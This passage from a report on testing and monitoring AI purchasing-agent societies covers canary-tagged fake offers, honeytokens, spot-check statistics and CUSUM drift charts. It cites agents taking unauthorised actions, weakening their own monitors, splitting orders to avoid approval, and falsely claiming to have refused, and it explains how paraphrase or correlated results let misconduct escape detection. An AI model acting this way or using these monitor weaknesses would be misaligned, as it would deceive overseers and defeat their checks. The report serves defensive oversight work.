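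Outside effects can also stay hidden much longer than three days. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. Four AI developers disclosed these cases between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody at the company noticed for 72 days.

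### One insertion from start to finish

Suppose the purchasing company wants to run the collusion test, in which a peer suggests splitting a $16,000 order for laboratory benches so that neither half needs human approval.

The oversight team starts by registering the test with people outside the agent society. The entry lists the text of the message, the name of the tested agent, the start and end times, the places where copies might turn up, and the person who can call off the test. Someone in finance and someone in security should know about the test. Otherwise, finance may pay for the benches mentioned in the test, and security may shut down an agent over a fraud that the company made up for it.

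The register belongs on a system that the agents can't read. TechRadar recommends the same for incident logs, on the grounds that agents have weakened their own monitors before. *Koney* (Kahlhofer, Golinelli and Rass, 2025) offers a useful model for the register. It describes an open-source tool that plants decoys, such as fake passwords, in business applications. The operator writes a policy document that lists each trap, where it goes and how to watch it, and the tool sets up, monitors and removes the traps. The tool also checks for conflicts, such as two policies that put a trap at the same file path. A similar check could stop two oversight teams from testing the same purchasing agent in the same hour.

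Next, the team gives the message a canary tag, a made-up quotation number. Agents have a reason to copy a quotation number, but not a random string at the end of a sentence. The tag also has to be unique. If quotation numbers have six random digits and the system holds 10,000 of them, a new one has about a 1% chance of matching a real quotation, and a clean-up that deletes every match would delete that quotation too. Eight random letters and digits give about 2.8 trillion possibilities, which practically removes the risk.

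The team then makes the consequential actions harmless. If the agent places its half of the order, the order goes to a mock supplier that confirms it and ships nothing, much as Siren's escaping agents land in a second sandbox. But the agent might do something unexpected, such as emailing a real manufacturer to ask for a better price. Nobody can build a substitute for every possible action, so the system should hold back any test-related action that has no substitute. The mock supplier also needs a name that no real business uses. Anthropic found that the fictional target in one of its incidents shared its name with a real website.

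Operators should rehearse a test before running it in the live system. Anthropic now asks outside partners who run cyber evaluations to verify before each one that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape beforehand under close human supervision. The purchasing company could use a script to send a tagged order through the system and confirm that it stops at the mock supplier.

The team also has to decide in advance what will end the test. It could reasonably end when the tag appears in a message to an outside address, when an agent outside the expected group acts on the offer, or after two hours. Software should enforce these conditions, because a person may notice too late. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. AISI is also adding real-time monitoring. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology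 chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* that detection after the fact won't be enough.

Stating limits also helps if they are worded as instructions. Anthropic recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. In Anthropic's own incidents, the false claim that Claude had no internet access may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

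While the test runs, the order system and the message log record what the agent does. The team should also save a copy of the agent's memory before the test, to compare with its memory afterward.

After getting the response, the team retracts the content. Deleting the original message is easy, but agents that have already copied it need a correction, such as a notice that the quotation is void and no benches are coming. This notice is true and doesn't reveal the test.

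Finally, the team searches for the tag in messages, memory, files, the ledger and the search indexes. It should repeat the search a week later, because an agent might have had the offer in its working context during the first search and saved it to memory afterwards. Old backups will still contain the tag, so the register entry has to stay open, with a reminder to search again whenever somebody restores a backup.

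### What a tag shows and what it misses

Searching for the quotation number returns a list of copies with their locations and times, which the overseers can use to reconstruct the number's route. It might appear in the tested agent's notes at 10:04, in a departmental summary at 17:00, and by the next morning in the notes of eleven agents that had read the summary. The overseers would learn that summaries spread content faster than direct messages do, which is useful regardless of what happened to the benches. But they couldn't tell from the search what the eleven agents thought of the offer, since an agent may copy the number into an order or into a warning.

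Paraphrase is a bigger problem. A note saying "the lab is splitting its bench order" passes on the content without the number, so a search for the number won't find it.

A small calculation with invented rates shows how much this matters. Suppose every agent that receives the content passes it on to two others, starting with the tested agent, and the number survives 70% of these retellings. After three rounds, 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 agents have received the content. The expected number whose copy still includes the tag is:

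2 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.7² + 8 × 0.7³ ≈ 6

So the company would find 6 of the 14 copies. At a survival rate of 40%, the expected number of tagged copies would fall from 0.8 in the first round to 0.64 in the second and 0.51 in the third, while the number of new copies doubled each round. The overseers would wrongly conclude that the rumour was dying out because they would see fewer tagged copies each round.

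Using several tags helps less than it seems to, because an agent that shortens a message will often drop them all at once. If a made-up quotation number, a made-up supplier and an odd price each survived 70% of retellings independently, at least one would survive 97% of them, but the figure is lower when tags tend to be dropped together.

A better remedy is for the memory system to record, outside the text, which messages an agent had read when it wrote each note. Overseers could then find every note written after contact with the test, and an agent couldn't remove the record by paraphrasing. Kahlhofer and colleagues do something similar in Koney, which labels each application it modifies and uses the labels to find what it has to remove. Source records overcount, since they would also flag a note about chairs that an agent wrote after reading the bench offer. The tag search therefore gives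 a minimum for the spread, and the source records give something close to a maximum.

Neither method would catch an agent that forgets the benches but learns to split orders. If it splits a chair order the following month, no text connects that order to the test. The company could detect this only by comparing how often agents that came into contact with the test split orders with how often similar agents that didn't do so.

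### Decoys that raise the alarm themselves

Unlike a canary tag, which overseers have to search for, a *honeytoken* alerts its owner when someone accesses it. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* defines it as data whose only purpose is to give this alert, such as a user account that nobody should use or a link that nobody should open. Defenders typically hide honeytokens in the credentials and configuration files that an intruder would search. Other researchers, including Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, have designed decoys specifically for AI intruders.

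Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has applied the idea to agents that are supposed to be working for their operator. *Containing AI agents with honeytokens*, published on 3 December 2026, combines such decoys with "inference hooks" to stop agents that go out of bounds. Judging by the name, these hooks are code that runs while the model is producing its output and can interrupt it. The hooks matter because an alert alone leaves the agent running until a person reads it, and an agent can do a lot in the meantime, as the 94 actions on the AWS decoy suggest.

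A test by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, gives some idea of how well it works to stop an agent when it touches a decoy. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes 152 runs in an imitation of a corporate cloud account, with agents told to look for ways to attack it. In some runs the researchers planted a decoy secret containing text meant to trigger the model's own safety refusals. Agents succeeded in at least one line of attack in 91% of runs without the decoy and in 15% of runs with it, and the decoy raised an alert in every case. This was a vendor's simulation, and the agents had orders to attack. An agent that drifts while ordering furniture may never go near a secret, in which case the decoy would not raise an alert.

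The number of alerts is also a poor measure of how much misconduct is occurring. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) models the incentives of an intruder who finds a key that may be real or fake. If the intruder gains 10 by using a real key and loses 30 by using a fake one, it is just willing to use a key when a quarter of the keys are fake, because 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30. The defender wants about that share of fakes, since a larger share would scare the intruder off.

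But checking the key first is also worth most to the intruder at that point, when 25% of keys are fake. A perfect check then saves an expected loss of 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. With 5% fakes it would save only 1.5. With 60% fakes the intruder would otherwise walk away, so the check is worth the expected gain from finding a real key, 0.4 × 10 = 4. These numbers are only an illustration, but Gans proves a general version of the result. He also shows that when checking gets cheaper, alerts can fall without any fall in attacks on real resources. His model assumes an intruder who weighs costs and benefits, which may not describe a confused purchasing agent. Even so, a company whose decoys stop producing alerts should check its real accounts before concluding that attacks have fallen.

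### Side effects on the other agents

Agents outside a test can act on its fake information as if it were real. Suppose the tested agent enters its half of the bench order in the shared ledger. A colleague sees the entry and cancels a real order for the same laboratory, which then gets no benches. The company could show the fake entry only to the tested agent, but agents that compared ledgers would then notice the difference. Kahlhofer and colleagues acknowledge that even in ordinary software, Koney can't guarantee its traps won't interfere with an application's genuine work. The company should therefore avoid tests involving goods that anyone needs that week, and check recent cancellations when the test ends.

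It can't rely on one sensible agent to contain the false information either. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* describes a laboratory test of ARTEX, an automated attack tool that runs three AI workers in parallel. One worker logged a warning about a dangerous planted file, but another opened the file. ARTEX can't share such warnings between workers in real time.

The opposite problem is that many agents report the same test. Suppose the company runs 20 tests a month, has one real incident, and receives five reports about each. Then 100 of the 105 reports concern tests, and a compliance officer who knows this will soon assume that the other five do too. The officer should investigate each report as if it were real, while someone else checks the register and, if the report concerns a test, steps in before the officer contacts a supplier or suspends an agent.

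If agents can see earlier reports, as they can with one of Siren's tools, the compliance officer gets fewer duplicate reports. But the test becomes harder to score, because an agent that stays silent because a colleague has already reported the offer has not failed, even if it had a duty to report.

A fake message can do its most lasting damage in long-term memory, where it can cause the drift that the test was supposed to detect. If the agents condense each day's messages into a few permanent notes, "A colleague offered to split the bench order (quotation K7R2M9QX)" may become "some departments split large orders to save time". The note has lost the tag and turned the fake offer into a general fact about the company, so the next agent to read it may reasonably take it as permission to split orders.

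Restoring the agent's memory from the copy saved before the test would remove the note but also erase a day of real work. Comparing that copy with the current memory and correcting only the notes written after the agent read the offer would do less damage. The simplest precaution is to retract the content before the nightly condensing starts, which is a good reason to run tests in the morning.

Records of tests can also end up in training data if the company uses its agents' logs to improve the next model. Anthropic found a leak of this general kind in 2026. A fraction of its training runs had accidentally used a model's chain of thought, which Anthropic works hard to avoid, and it traced the leak to several misconfigurations.

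A model may also apply what it learns in training where it doesn't belong. In February, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had learned from training tasks that did. Anthropic rolled back three days of training to remove it. A purchasing model trained on test records might address imaginary auditors. It might also learn the misconduct itself, because the log of an agent that split the order and got its benches confirmed looks like a success. Filtering the logs by tag would miss the paraphrased copies, so the company should use the register to exclude everything written between the insertion and the final search by the tested agent or any agent that came into contact with the test.

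## How many spot-checks are needed and what they guarantee

Suppose the purchasing company plants 300 budget messages over a month and no agent accepts the offer. The agents may be honest, or they may accept one such offer in every 150, which would still give the company about a 13% chance of seeing no acceptances that month. Most of the methods below come from medicine and survey research, which have dealt with this problem for decades. The purchasing figures are calculated from invented inputs, and the measurements of AI models come from simulations or offline tests.

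### The chance of seeing a failure

Let *p* be the test failure rate. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If agents fail 1% of tests, 50 tests have a 39% chance of catching at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 tests, or 2,995 if the failure rate is 0.1%.

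The same formula works backwards. After n clean tests, the company can ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record would become a surprise. If "surprise" means a chance of 5% or less, it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and gets:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%.

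| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Chance of seeing a failure if the rate is 1% | Chance if the rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The bound means that if the rate were 1% or more, 300 tests would all come out clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the company believed before the tests. Even 300 clean tests don't clearly separate a bad rate from a tolerable one. By the likelihood formula in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), they make a 1% rate only about 4.5 times less plausible relative to a 0.5% rate than it was before the tests. Making it ten times less plausible takes 458 clean tests.

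The 95% confidence level is a convention, and an overseer facing higher stakes can choose a higher one. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) uses the same formula at the 99% level to plan audits of AI research agents. At that level, ruling out a 1% rate takes 459 clean runs instead of 299.

It's also a mistake to use the bound as an estimate, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns. Suppose one team of agents passes all 300 of its tests, and another fails 15 of 3,000. The bounds are 1.0% and 0.8%, so a manager who compares them will prefer the second team, even though it is the only one that has failed any tests. The first team's bound is higher only because it had fewer tests.

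### When some tests fail

If 3 of the 300 tests fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 1%. The usual textbook formula adds a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives a range from −0.1% to 2.1%, but a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the formula does even worse because it gives a margin of zero. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the formula is erratic well beyond such extreme cases, and that the common textbook advice on when to trust it is also unreliable.

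The *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this by applying the earlier reasoning twice, once for each end. For 3 failures in 300 checks, the upper end is the failure rate at which 3 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. This gives an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. The interval tends to be slightly wider than necessary because failures come in whole numbers, but for oversight it is better to be too wide than too narrow.

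A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% risk of error between its two ends, so after 300 clean tests its upper limit is 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for a one-sided interval. The company should say which kind it is reporting.

The company can still establish a 1% bound if it allows for failures, but it needs more tests: 473 in total if it allows one failure, and 628 if it allows two. It has to choose the number of tests and the pass rule in advance. If it plans 299 tests but extends to 473 after seeing one failure, it gives the agents a second chance to pass, and agents with a true failure rate of 1% will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own error calculation.

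### Finding drifted agents in a society of fixed size

The company may care less about a failure rate than about whether any of its 1,000 agents have drifted. Suppose 10 have, and that a test always exposes a drifted agent. If the company never tests the same agent twice, the chance of missing all 10 with n tests is:

(990 ÷ 1,000) × (989 ÷ 999) × (988 ÷ 998) × …, with n factors

The product falls below 5% at n = 258. That is 41 fewer tests than the 299 in the previous calculation, because the company doesn't retest agents it has already cleared.

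The number of tests needed depends much more on the share of drifted agents than on the size of the society. With 100 drifted agents among 10,000, the company needs 294 tests, hardly more than before. But spot-checks are a poor way to find a single drifted agent, because in a society of 1,000 the company would have to test 950 agents for a 95% chance of including that one.

It is far too optimistic to assume that a test always exposes a drifted agent. If drifted agents fail only 30% of their tests and other agents never fail, a random test has a 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3% chance of producing a failure. The company then needs about 998 independent random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing a different agent each time reduces this to about 863 tests, which still covers most of the society.

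Misconduct that occurs only some of the time appears to be normal for current agents. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models 2,128 times in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each run. In this study "damage" meant an irreversible change outside the agent's assignment. No combination of model and task produced damage on every run. Among the 13 damaging combinations in the main development set, a single clean run missed the problem 80% of the time. (The figure was 57.5% in a smaller set that Khurdi held back for confirmation, but that set had only five such combinations, and Khurdi considers it too small to confirm anything.)

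The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs, when it should have stopped and waited for an approval board. At that rate, an overseer would need to run that task 18 times for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. The company should therefore repeat tests on one agent if it wants to clear a suspect, and spread them across the society if it has no suspect.

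### Why 300 tests may carry the information of 12

All these calculations assume the tests are independent, but the purchasing agents share a model, instructions and notes. If the wording of a fake offer leads one agent to refuse, it will probably lead the others to refuse too, so 50 refusals may provide little more evidence than one.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose a group contains *m* tests, each with failure probability p, and the correlation between any two results is *ρ*. At ρ = 0, one result says nothing about the next. At ρ = 1, every agent in the group does the same thing. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the variance of the number of failures for repeated runs of a model:

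variance = m × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent tests. The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which correlation multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the *effective number of tests*.

If the company runs six scenarios on 50 agents each, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 300 tests then provide about as much information as 300 ÷ 25.5 ≈ 12 independent tests. Using 12 in the zero-failure formula raises the upper bound from 1% to about 22%.

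This is an approximation, and statisticians disagree about whether to use it. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into an exact formula, which assumes a whole number of independent tests, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate. That model gives a bound of about 11% for this example. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) does combine exact intervals with effective sample sizes, and describes the method as generally conservative. If all 50 agents in each group always behaved identically, the company would have only six tests, and the bound would be 39%. The company could report both the 11% and 22% bounds, which are far above 1%, with the method behind each.

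Most of the published measurements of ρ concern models' judgments rather than their misconduct, and they are high:

- In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated judgments by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model, going from ten judgments to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.
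- Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models together gave about 1.6 independent evaluations, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared errors in rough numerical estimates. They correlated at 0.73–0.91 between two runs of one model and at 0.37–0.60 between different models.

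The correlation was lower in Khurdi's simulation, which comes closer to misconduct. Across 100 combinations of model and task, the damage results of repeated runs correlated at about 0.21. But even at ρ = 0.2, the company's six groups of 50 would have an effective number of about 28 and a bound of about 10%.

The best remedy is to write more scenarios. The table shows different ways to spread the same 300 tests, again using ρ = 0.5 and the approximate formula.

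| Scenarios × agents per scenario | Effective number of tests | Approximate bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 60 × 5 | 100 | 3% |
| 6 × 50 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 × 300 | 2 | 78% |

With a single scenario, the effective number of tests cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a million tests would count as two. Scenarios that share a template are also less independent than they look. This is a concern for Siren too, because its 1,700 scenarios share 26 sandboxes.

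How much this matters depends on what the company wants to conclude. If it sends 300 randomly drawn agents the same message on the same day, the random draw guarantees the original 1% bound for that message on that day, as long as the agents don't discuss it. *Shared Item-Level Error* gives some support for this, since it found that two runs of a model making numerical estimates erred almost independently once the typical error on that question had been removed. But the company has learned very little about other offers to hide an overrun, because it has tried only one. Most overseers want a conclusion about such offers in general, so they should count scenarios as well as agents.

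### Choosing which agents to test

The company can choose which agents to test in three ways. In *random selection*, every agent has the same chance of being tested, so the formulas above apply directly. In *stratified selection*, the company divides the agents into groups and fixes the number of tests in each, so that no group goes untested by chance. In *risk-weighted selection*, it gives more tests to the agents it worries about most.

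Suppose 800 of the agents buy office supplies, 150 buy computers and laboratory equipment, and 50 handle construction contracts, which involve the most money. A stratified plan that divides 300 tests in proportion to these numbers gives the construction agents only 15. If they pass all 15, their failure rate could still be 18%. The company therefore gives each group 100 tests.

| Group | Agents | Tests | Failures | Agents that each test represents |
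|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | 800 | 100 | 1 | 8 |
| Computers and laboratory | 150 | 100 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Construction | 50 | 100 | 12 | 0.5 |

The raw failure rate is 15 out of 300, or 5%. This is far too high for the company as a whole because the tests went disproportionately to its worst group. To correct for that, the company weights each failure by the number of agents its test represents:

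(1 × 8 + 2 × 1.5 + 12 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 1.7%

The general rule is to weight each result by one divided by its chance of selection. The company has to record that chance when it draws the sample, because nobody can reconstruct it later from an investigator's hunches. Weighting can't correct for agents that had no chance of selection, so the company has to give even the agents it trusts some chance of being checked.

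Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 0.84 percentage points, against 0.75 for a simple random sample of the same size. One more failure among the office-supply agents would raise the estimate from 1.7% to 2.5%, while one more among the construction agents would barely change it. But the company learns that its construction agents fail about 12% of the time, which is probably what it most needed to know.

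A clean result also gives a weaker guarantee under this plan. With 300 clean tests, the worst case is that all the misconduct is among the office-supply agents, who make up 80% of the society but received only a third of the tests. Their 100 clean tests are consistent with a misconduct rate of up to 3.0%, so the bound for the whole society is 0.8 × 3.0% = 2.4% instead of 1%. A reasonable compromise is to select most agents at random, add tests for the risky groups, and report the two sets of results both separately and together.

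### What the guarantee assumes

The 95% guarantee depends on several conditions, and an ordinary testing programme could easily break most of them.

| Assumption | What breaks it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent and every working hour can be selected, with a known chance | Running all the tests in the morning, when it is easier to clean up afterwards | The bound doesn't cover the afternoon |
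| Results are independent | A shared model, shared notes or a reused scenario | The effective number of tests falls |
| The failure rate is constant | A model update or drift partway through | The result is an average over the period and may hide a recent rise |
| The scoring catches every failure | Grading what the agent said instead of what it did | The true rate can exceed the bound |
| The company fixed the number of tests and the pass rule in advance | Adding tests until the result looks good | The chance of false reassurance exceeds 5% |
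| Agents treat a test like a real offer | Agents that recognise tests | The bound covers only behavior under test |

Some of these errors are easy to correct once they have been measured. If the scoring catches only 80% of failures, a bound of 1% on recorded failures becomes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25% on actual ones. But the error isn't always random. Khurdi found that one family of models made the forbidden change while claiming to have refused. A grader that read only the transcripts would have scored all those runs as safe, however many there were.

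Correlation does more damage when misconduct takes several steps or several agents. In the test where two agents split a bench order to avoid human approval, suppose each agent would go along 1% of the time. If they decide independently, the scheme succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If both agree whenever they have read the same careless note, and never otherwise, it succeeds once in 100. Testing one agent at a time would give 1% in both cases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a hidden common cause of this kind to show that their own guarantee requires the success rate to stay low whatever has happened before, not just on average.

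### From test failures to misconduct in ordinary work

To get from the test failure rate to a rate of misconduct, the company also needs to know how often real opportunities arise and how tempting they are. Misconduct in ordinary work is a sum over the kinds of opportunity:

expected misconduct = sum of (real opportunities of each kind × chance that an agent takes one of that kind)

Suppose the company tests mild, moderate and strong temptations equally, and the agents fail 0.1%, 2% and 30% of them, respectively. The overall test failure rate is 10.7%. If 90% of real opportunities are mild, 9% are moderate and 1% are strong, the failure rate weighted to that mix is 0.57%.

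That would still be a lot of misconduct in a large society. If each agent gets one real opportunity a month, about 83,000 agents will have a million opportunities in a year. At a rate of 0.57%, they would commit 5,700 violations, 3,000 of them under the rare strong temptations. At 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean tests to rule out, there would still be 1,000 violations. Even at one in a million, there would be a 63% chance of at least one violation during the year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, because a thousand mislabelled stationery orders would be a nuisance but a single leaked customer database might be a disaster.

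Ruling out a harm rate of one in a million would take about three million clean, independent tests. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, overseers should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other evidence.

One alternative is to forecast rare failures from how close models came to failing in tests. A model may refuse a request in one run and comply in another, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each request's probability of producing the bad behavior. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to the larger number of requests expected in use. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their forecasts of power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions were also fairly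 accurate. The company could do something similar by running each of 1,000 fake offers many times and studying the few that agents come closest to accepting.

These were offline experiments, and the forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. If they don't, Kaur points out, a clean test result puts no upper limit on the real failure rate unless the evaluator can justify some link between the two distributions. Suppose all 300 tests involve a stranger offering to hide an overrun on furniture, while the real offers come from trusted partners in the last week of the quarter. The agents could pass every test and still accept every real offer. Kaur also compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests, and found that the harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real requests.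 But the real requests were mostly ordinary use, so the harmful prompts may still resemble those of actual attackers.

Real agents can also try again after failing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps, in which an agent is tested ten times on each step and fails every time. They calculate how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make in use before its risk of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps its progress. Agents that share memory are closer to the second case, since one agent may find another's half-finished workaround in the notes. Both figures assume that an agent is never more likely to complete a step in use than it was in the tests, which the tests can't check.

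The number of real opportunities is uncertain too, but the company can estimate it by reading a random sample of ordinary messages. With one opportunity per agent per month and 200 messages per agent per day, about one message in 6,000 contains an opportunity. To find ten opportunities, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 messages, which would take one person 104 working days. Software could narrow the search by picking out messages that mention budgets, approvals or mistakes, provided people also read some of the messages it rejects.

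## Detecting drift over time and responding to an alarm

Suppose the purchasing agents fail 2% of their tests in June. That figure alone can't show drift, because the agents may have failed 2% since the company switched them on. The company needs an earlier figure from the same kind of test, and enough tests at both dates to separate a real change from luck. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that telling a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 2% takes about 860 tests before the change and 860 after it, by the same formula. At ten tests a day, the second batch would take almost three months, so the company will want to look at the results sooner.

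The purchasing figures below are calculated from invented inputs, and the studies of AI agents are simulations or offline tests. One of the charts comes from a real production line, but it monitors electronic parts.

### Why checking after every result causes false alarms

Suppose the true failure rate stays at 0.5% and the company plans 300 tests, using the usual 5% significance level. If it checks the results once, at the end, it needs at least five failures to conclude that the rate has risen, and that many occur by chance only 1.8% of the time.

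Applying the same standard after every result means that one failure in the first 10 tests, or two in the first 71, triggers an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm within the 300 tests is then about 13%, and it keeps growing as testing continues because each new result could trigger another.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, raises this problem for deployed language models and recommends methods whose guarantees hold no matter when the observer decides to stop. To detect a change, Xie recommends alarms that balance false alarms against detection delay. The best known is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, from 1954.

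### A running total of the evidence

The chart keeps one number, which starts at zero and changes after each test. The company first chooses an acceptable failure rate, here 0.5%, and a rate that it wants to detect quickly, here 2%. Each result then adds the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 2% than at 0.5%:

failure: ln(0.02 ÷ 0.005) = +1.386

pass: ln(0.98 ÷ 0.995) = −0.0152

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score)

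It takes 92 passes to cancel one failure. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise passes from a long good period would offset later failures. Without this floor, the total would average about −8.2 after 1,000 tests at the acceptable rate. If the agents then drifted to a 2% failure rate, it would take roughly 640 more tests just to return to zero.

Suppose the company sets the alarm line at 4.5. Three failures in a row bring the total to only 4.16, but four failures within 72 tests always cross the line. If the failure rate rises to 2%, the total gains an average of (0.02 × 1.386) − (0.98 × 0.0152) ≈ 0.0128 per test, so it should reach the line after about 350 tests (4.5 ÷ 0.0128). A fuller calculation that allows for the floor at zero gives an average of about 310.

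The company can move the line. The table assumes ten independent tests a day.

| Alarm line | Average delay after a rise to 2% | Average time between false alarms at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 200 tests (20 days) | 3,500 tests (1 year) |
| 4.5 | 310 tests (1 month) | 17,000 tests (nearly 5 years) |
| 6.0 | 430 tests (6 weeks) | 78,000 tests (21 years) |

Each time the company raises the line by 1.5, it waits 11 or 12 days longer to detect the rise, but false alarms become nearly five times rarer. No other method would do much better on the same data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that the delay has a mathematical lower limit for any given rate of false alarms, and that the CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become rare.

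Sandia National Laboratories uses almost the same chart on a production line for an expensive electronic part. *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data* (Crowder, 2023) describes the chart, which also has an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% and sounds an alarm after four failures within about 95 parts. When Crowder applied it to past production data, it flagged four failures in 61 parts. The problem did not persist, and the overall failure rate was 0.2%. A purchasing company should expect some alarms like this, which reflect a temporary rise in failures rather than lasting drift.

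### What can make the chart misleading

The delay depends heavily on the size of the change. If the agents' failure rate only doubles, to 1%, the total tends to fall more between failures than each failure raises it, so it crosses the line only after an unlucky cluster of failures. In the purchasing example, this takes about 1,500 tests on average, or five months. The delay also varies widely at the same failure rate. For Sandia's chart, Crowder found a median of 881 parts at a failure rate of 1%, but 5% of alarms came within 172 parts and another 5% took more than 3,500.

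The same calculation shows why the company needs a good estimate of the agents' initial failure rate. If the agents have always failed 1% of tests but the company believes the rate is 0.5%, it will get a false alarm about every five months.

Correlated results also cause false alarms. *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, by Mousavi and Reynolds, describes two charts that were set to give a false alarm about every 29,000 results. With a correlation of 0.1 between one result and the next, they gave one every 10,000 to 12,700. The company would create this kind of correlation if it ran one scenario on 50 agents in a row, because a confusing message would then produce a burst of failures. Running the scenarios in random order would help break up the bursts.

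A chart set up for one model may also fail on another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers tuned a CUSUM on GPT-4o mini and applied it unchanged to conversations with two other models. It detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. This is a small offline experiment on conversations, but a company that replaces its model should expect to set up its chart again.

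Finally, a chart of the whole society doesn't show which agents have drifted. The company would do better to keep a few charts for groups such as the construction buyers, and test individual agents after an alarm. Ten tests a day are too few to chart each of the 1,000 agents separately, because each would be tested only once every 100 days.

### When normal behavior is supposed to change

Purchasing agents should learn which suppliers deliver late and which forms finance prefers. A monitor that compares their behavior with a fixed baseline may flag this learning as drift. If the monitor keeps updating the baseline, it may miss real drift because the changed behavior becomes part of the baseline.

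*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this problem in a simulation. Five agents running on GPT-4o mini asked one another questions and saved the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed from time to time. At each step, the researchers asked the agents a set of questions and reduced all the replies to one number describing the state of the whole group. Their chart raised an alarm when this number strayed too far from its average over a reference period.

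The chart repeatedly flagged ordinary learning when its reference period was fixed. Using the latest 200 steps as the reference removed most of these false alarms. The researchers then made one agent start giving a planted phrase instead of its real answers, eventually about 75% of the time. The chart with the moving reference detected this change when it happened over 10 steps. When the change was spread over 800 steps, the reference shifted along with the agent's behavior, so the chart raised few alarms while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined.

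Larger simulations, which replaced the language models with a simple rule for copying answers, gave a more worrying result. In one configuration, 100 saboteurs among 100,000 agents spread their phrase to 57% of the others, and the chart raised fewer alarms than in matched runs without saboteurs.
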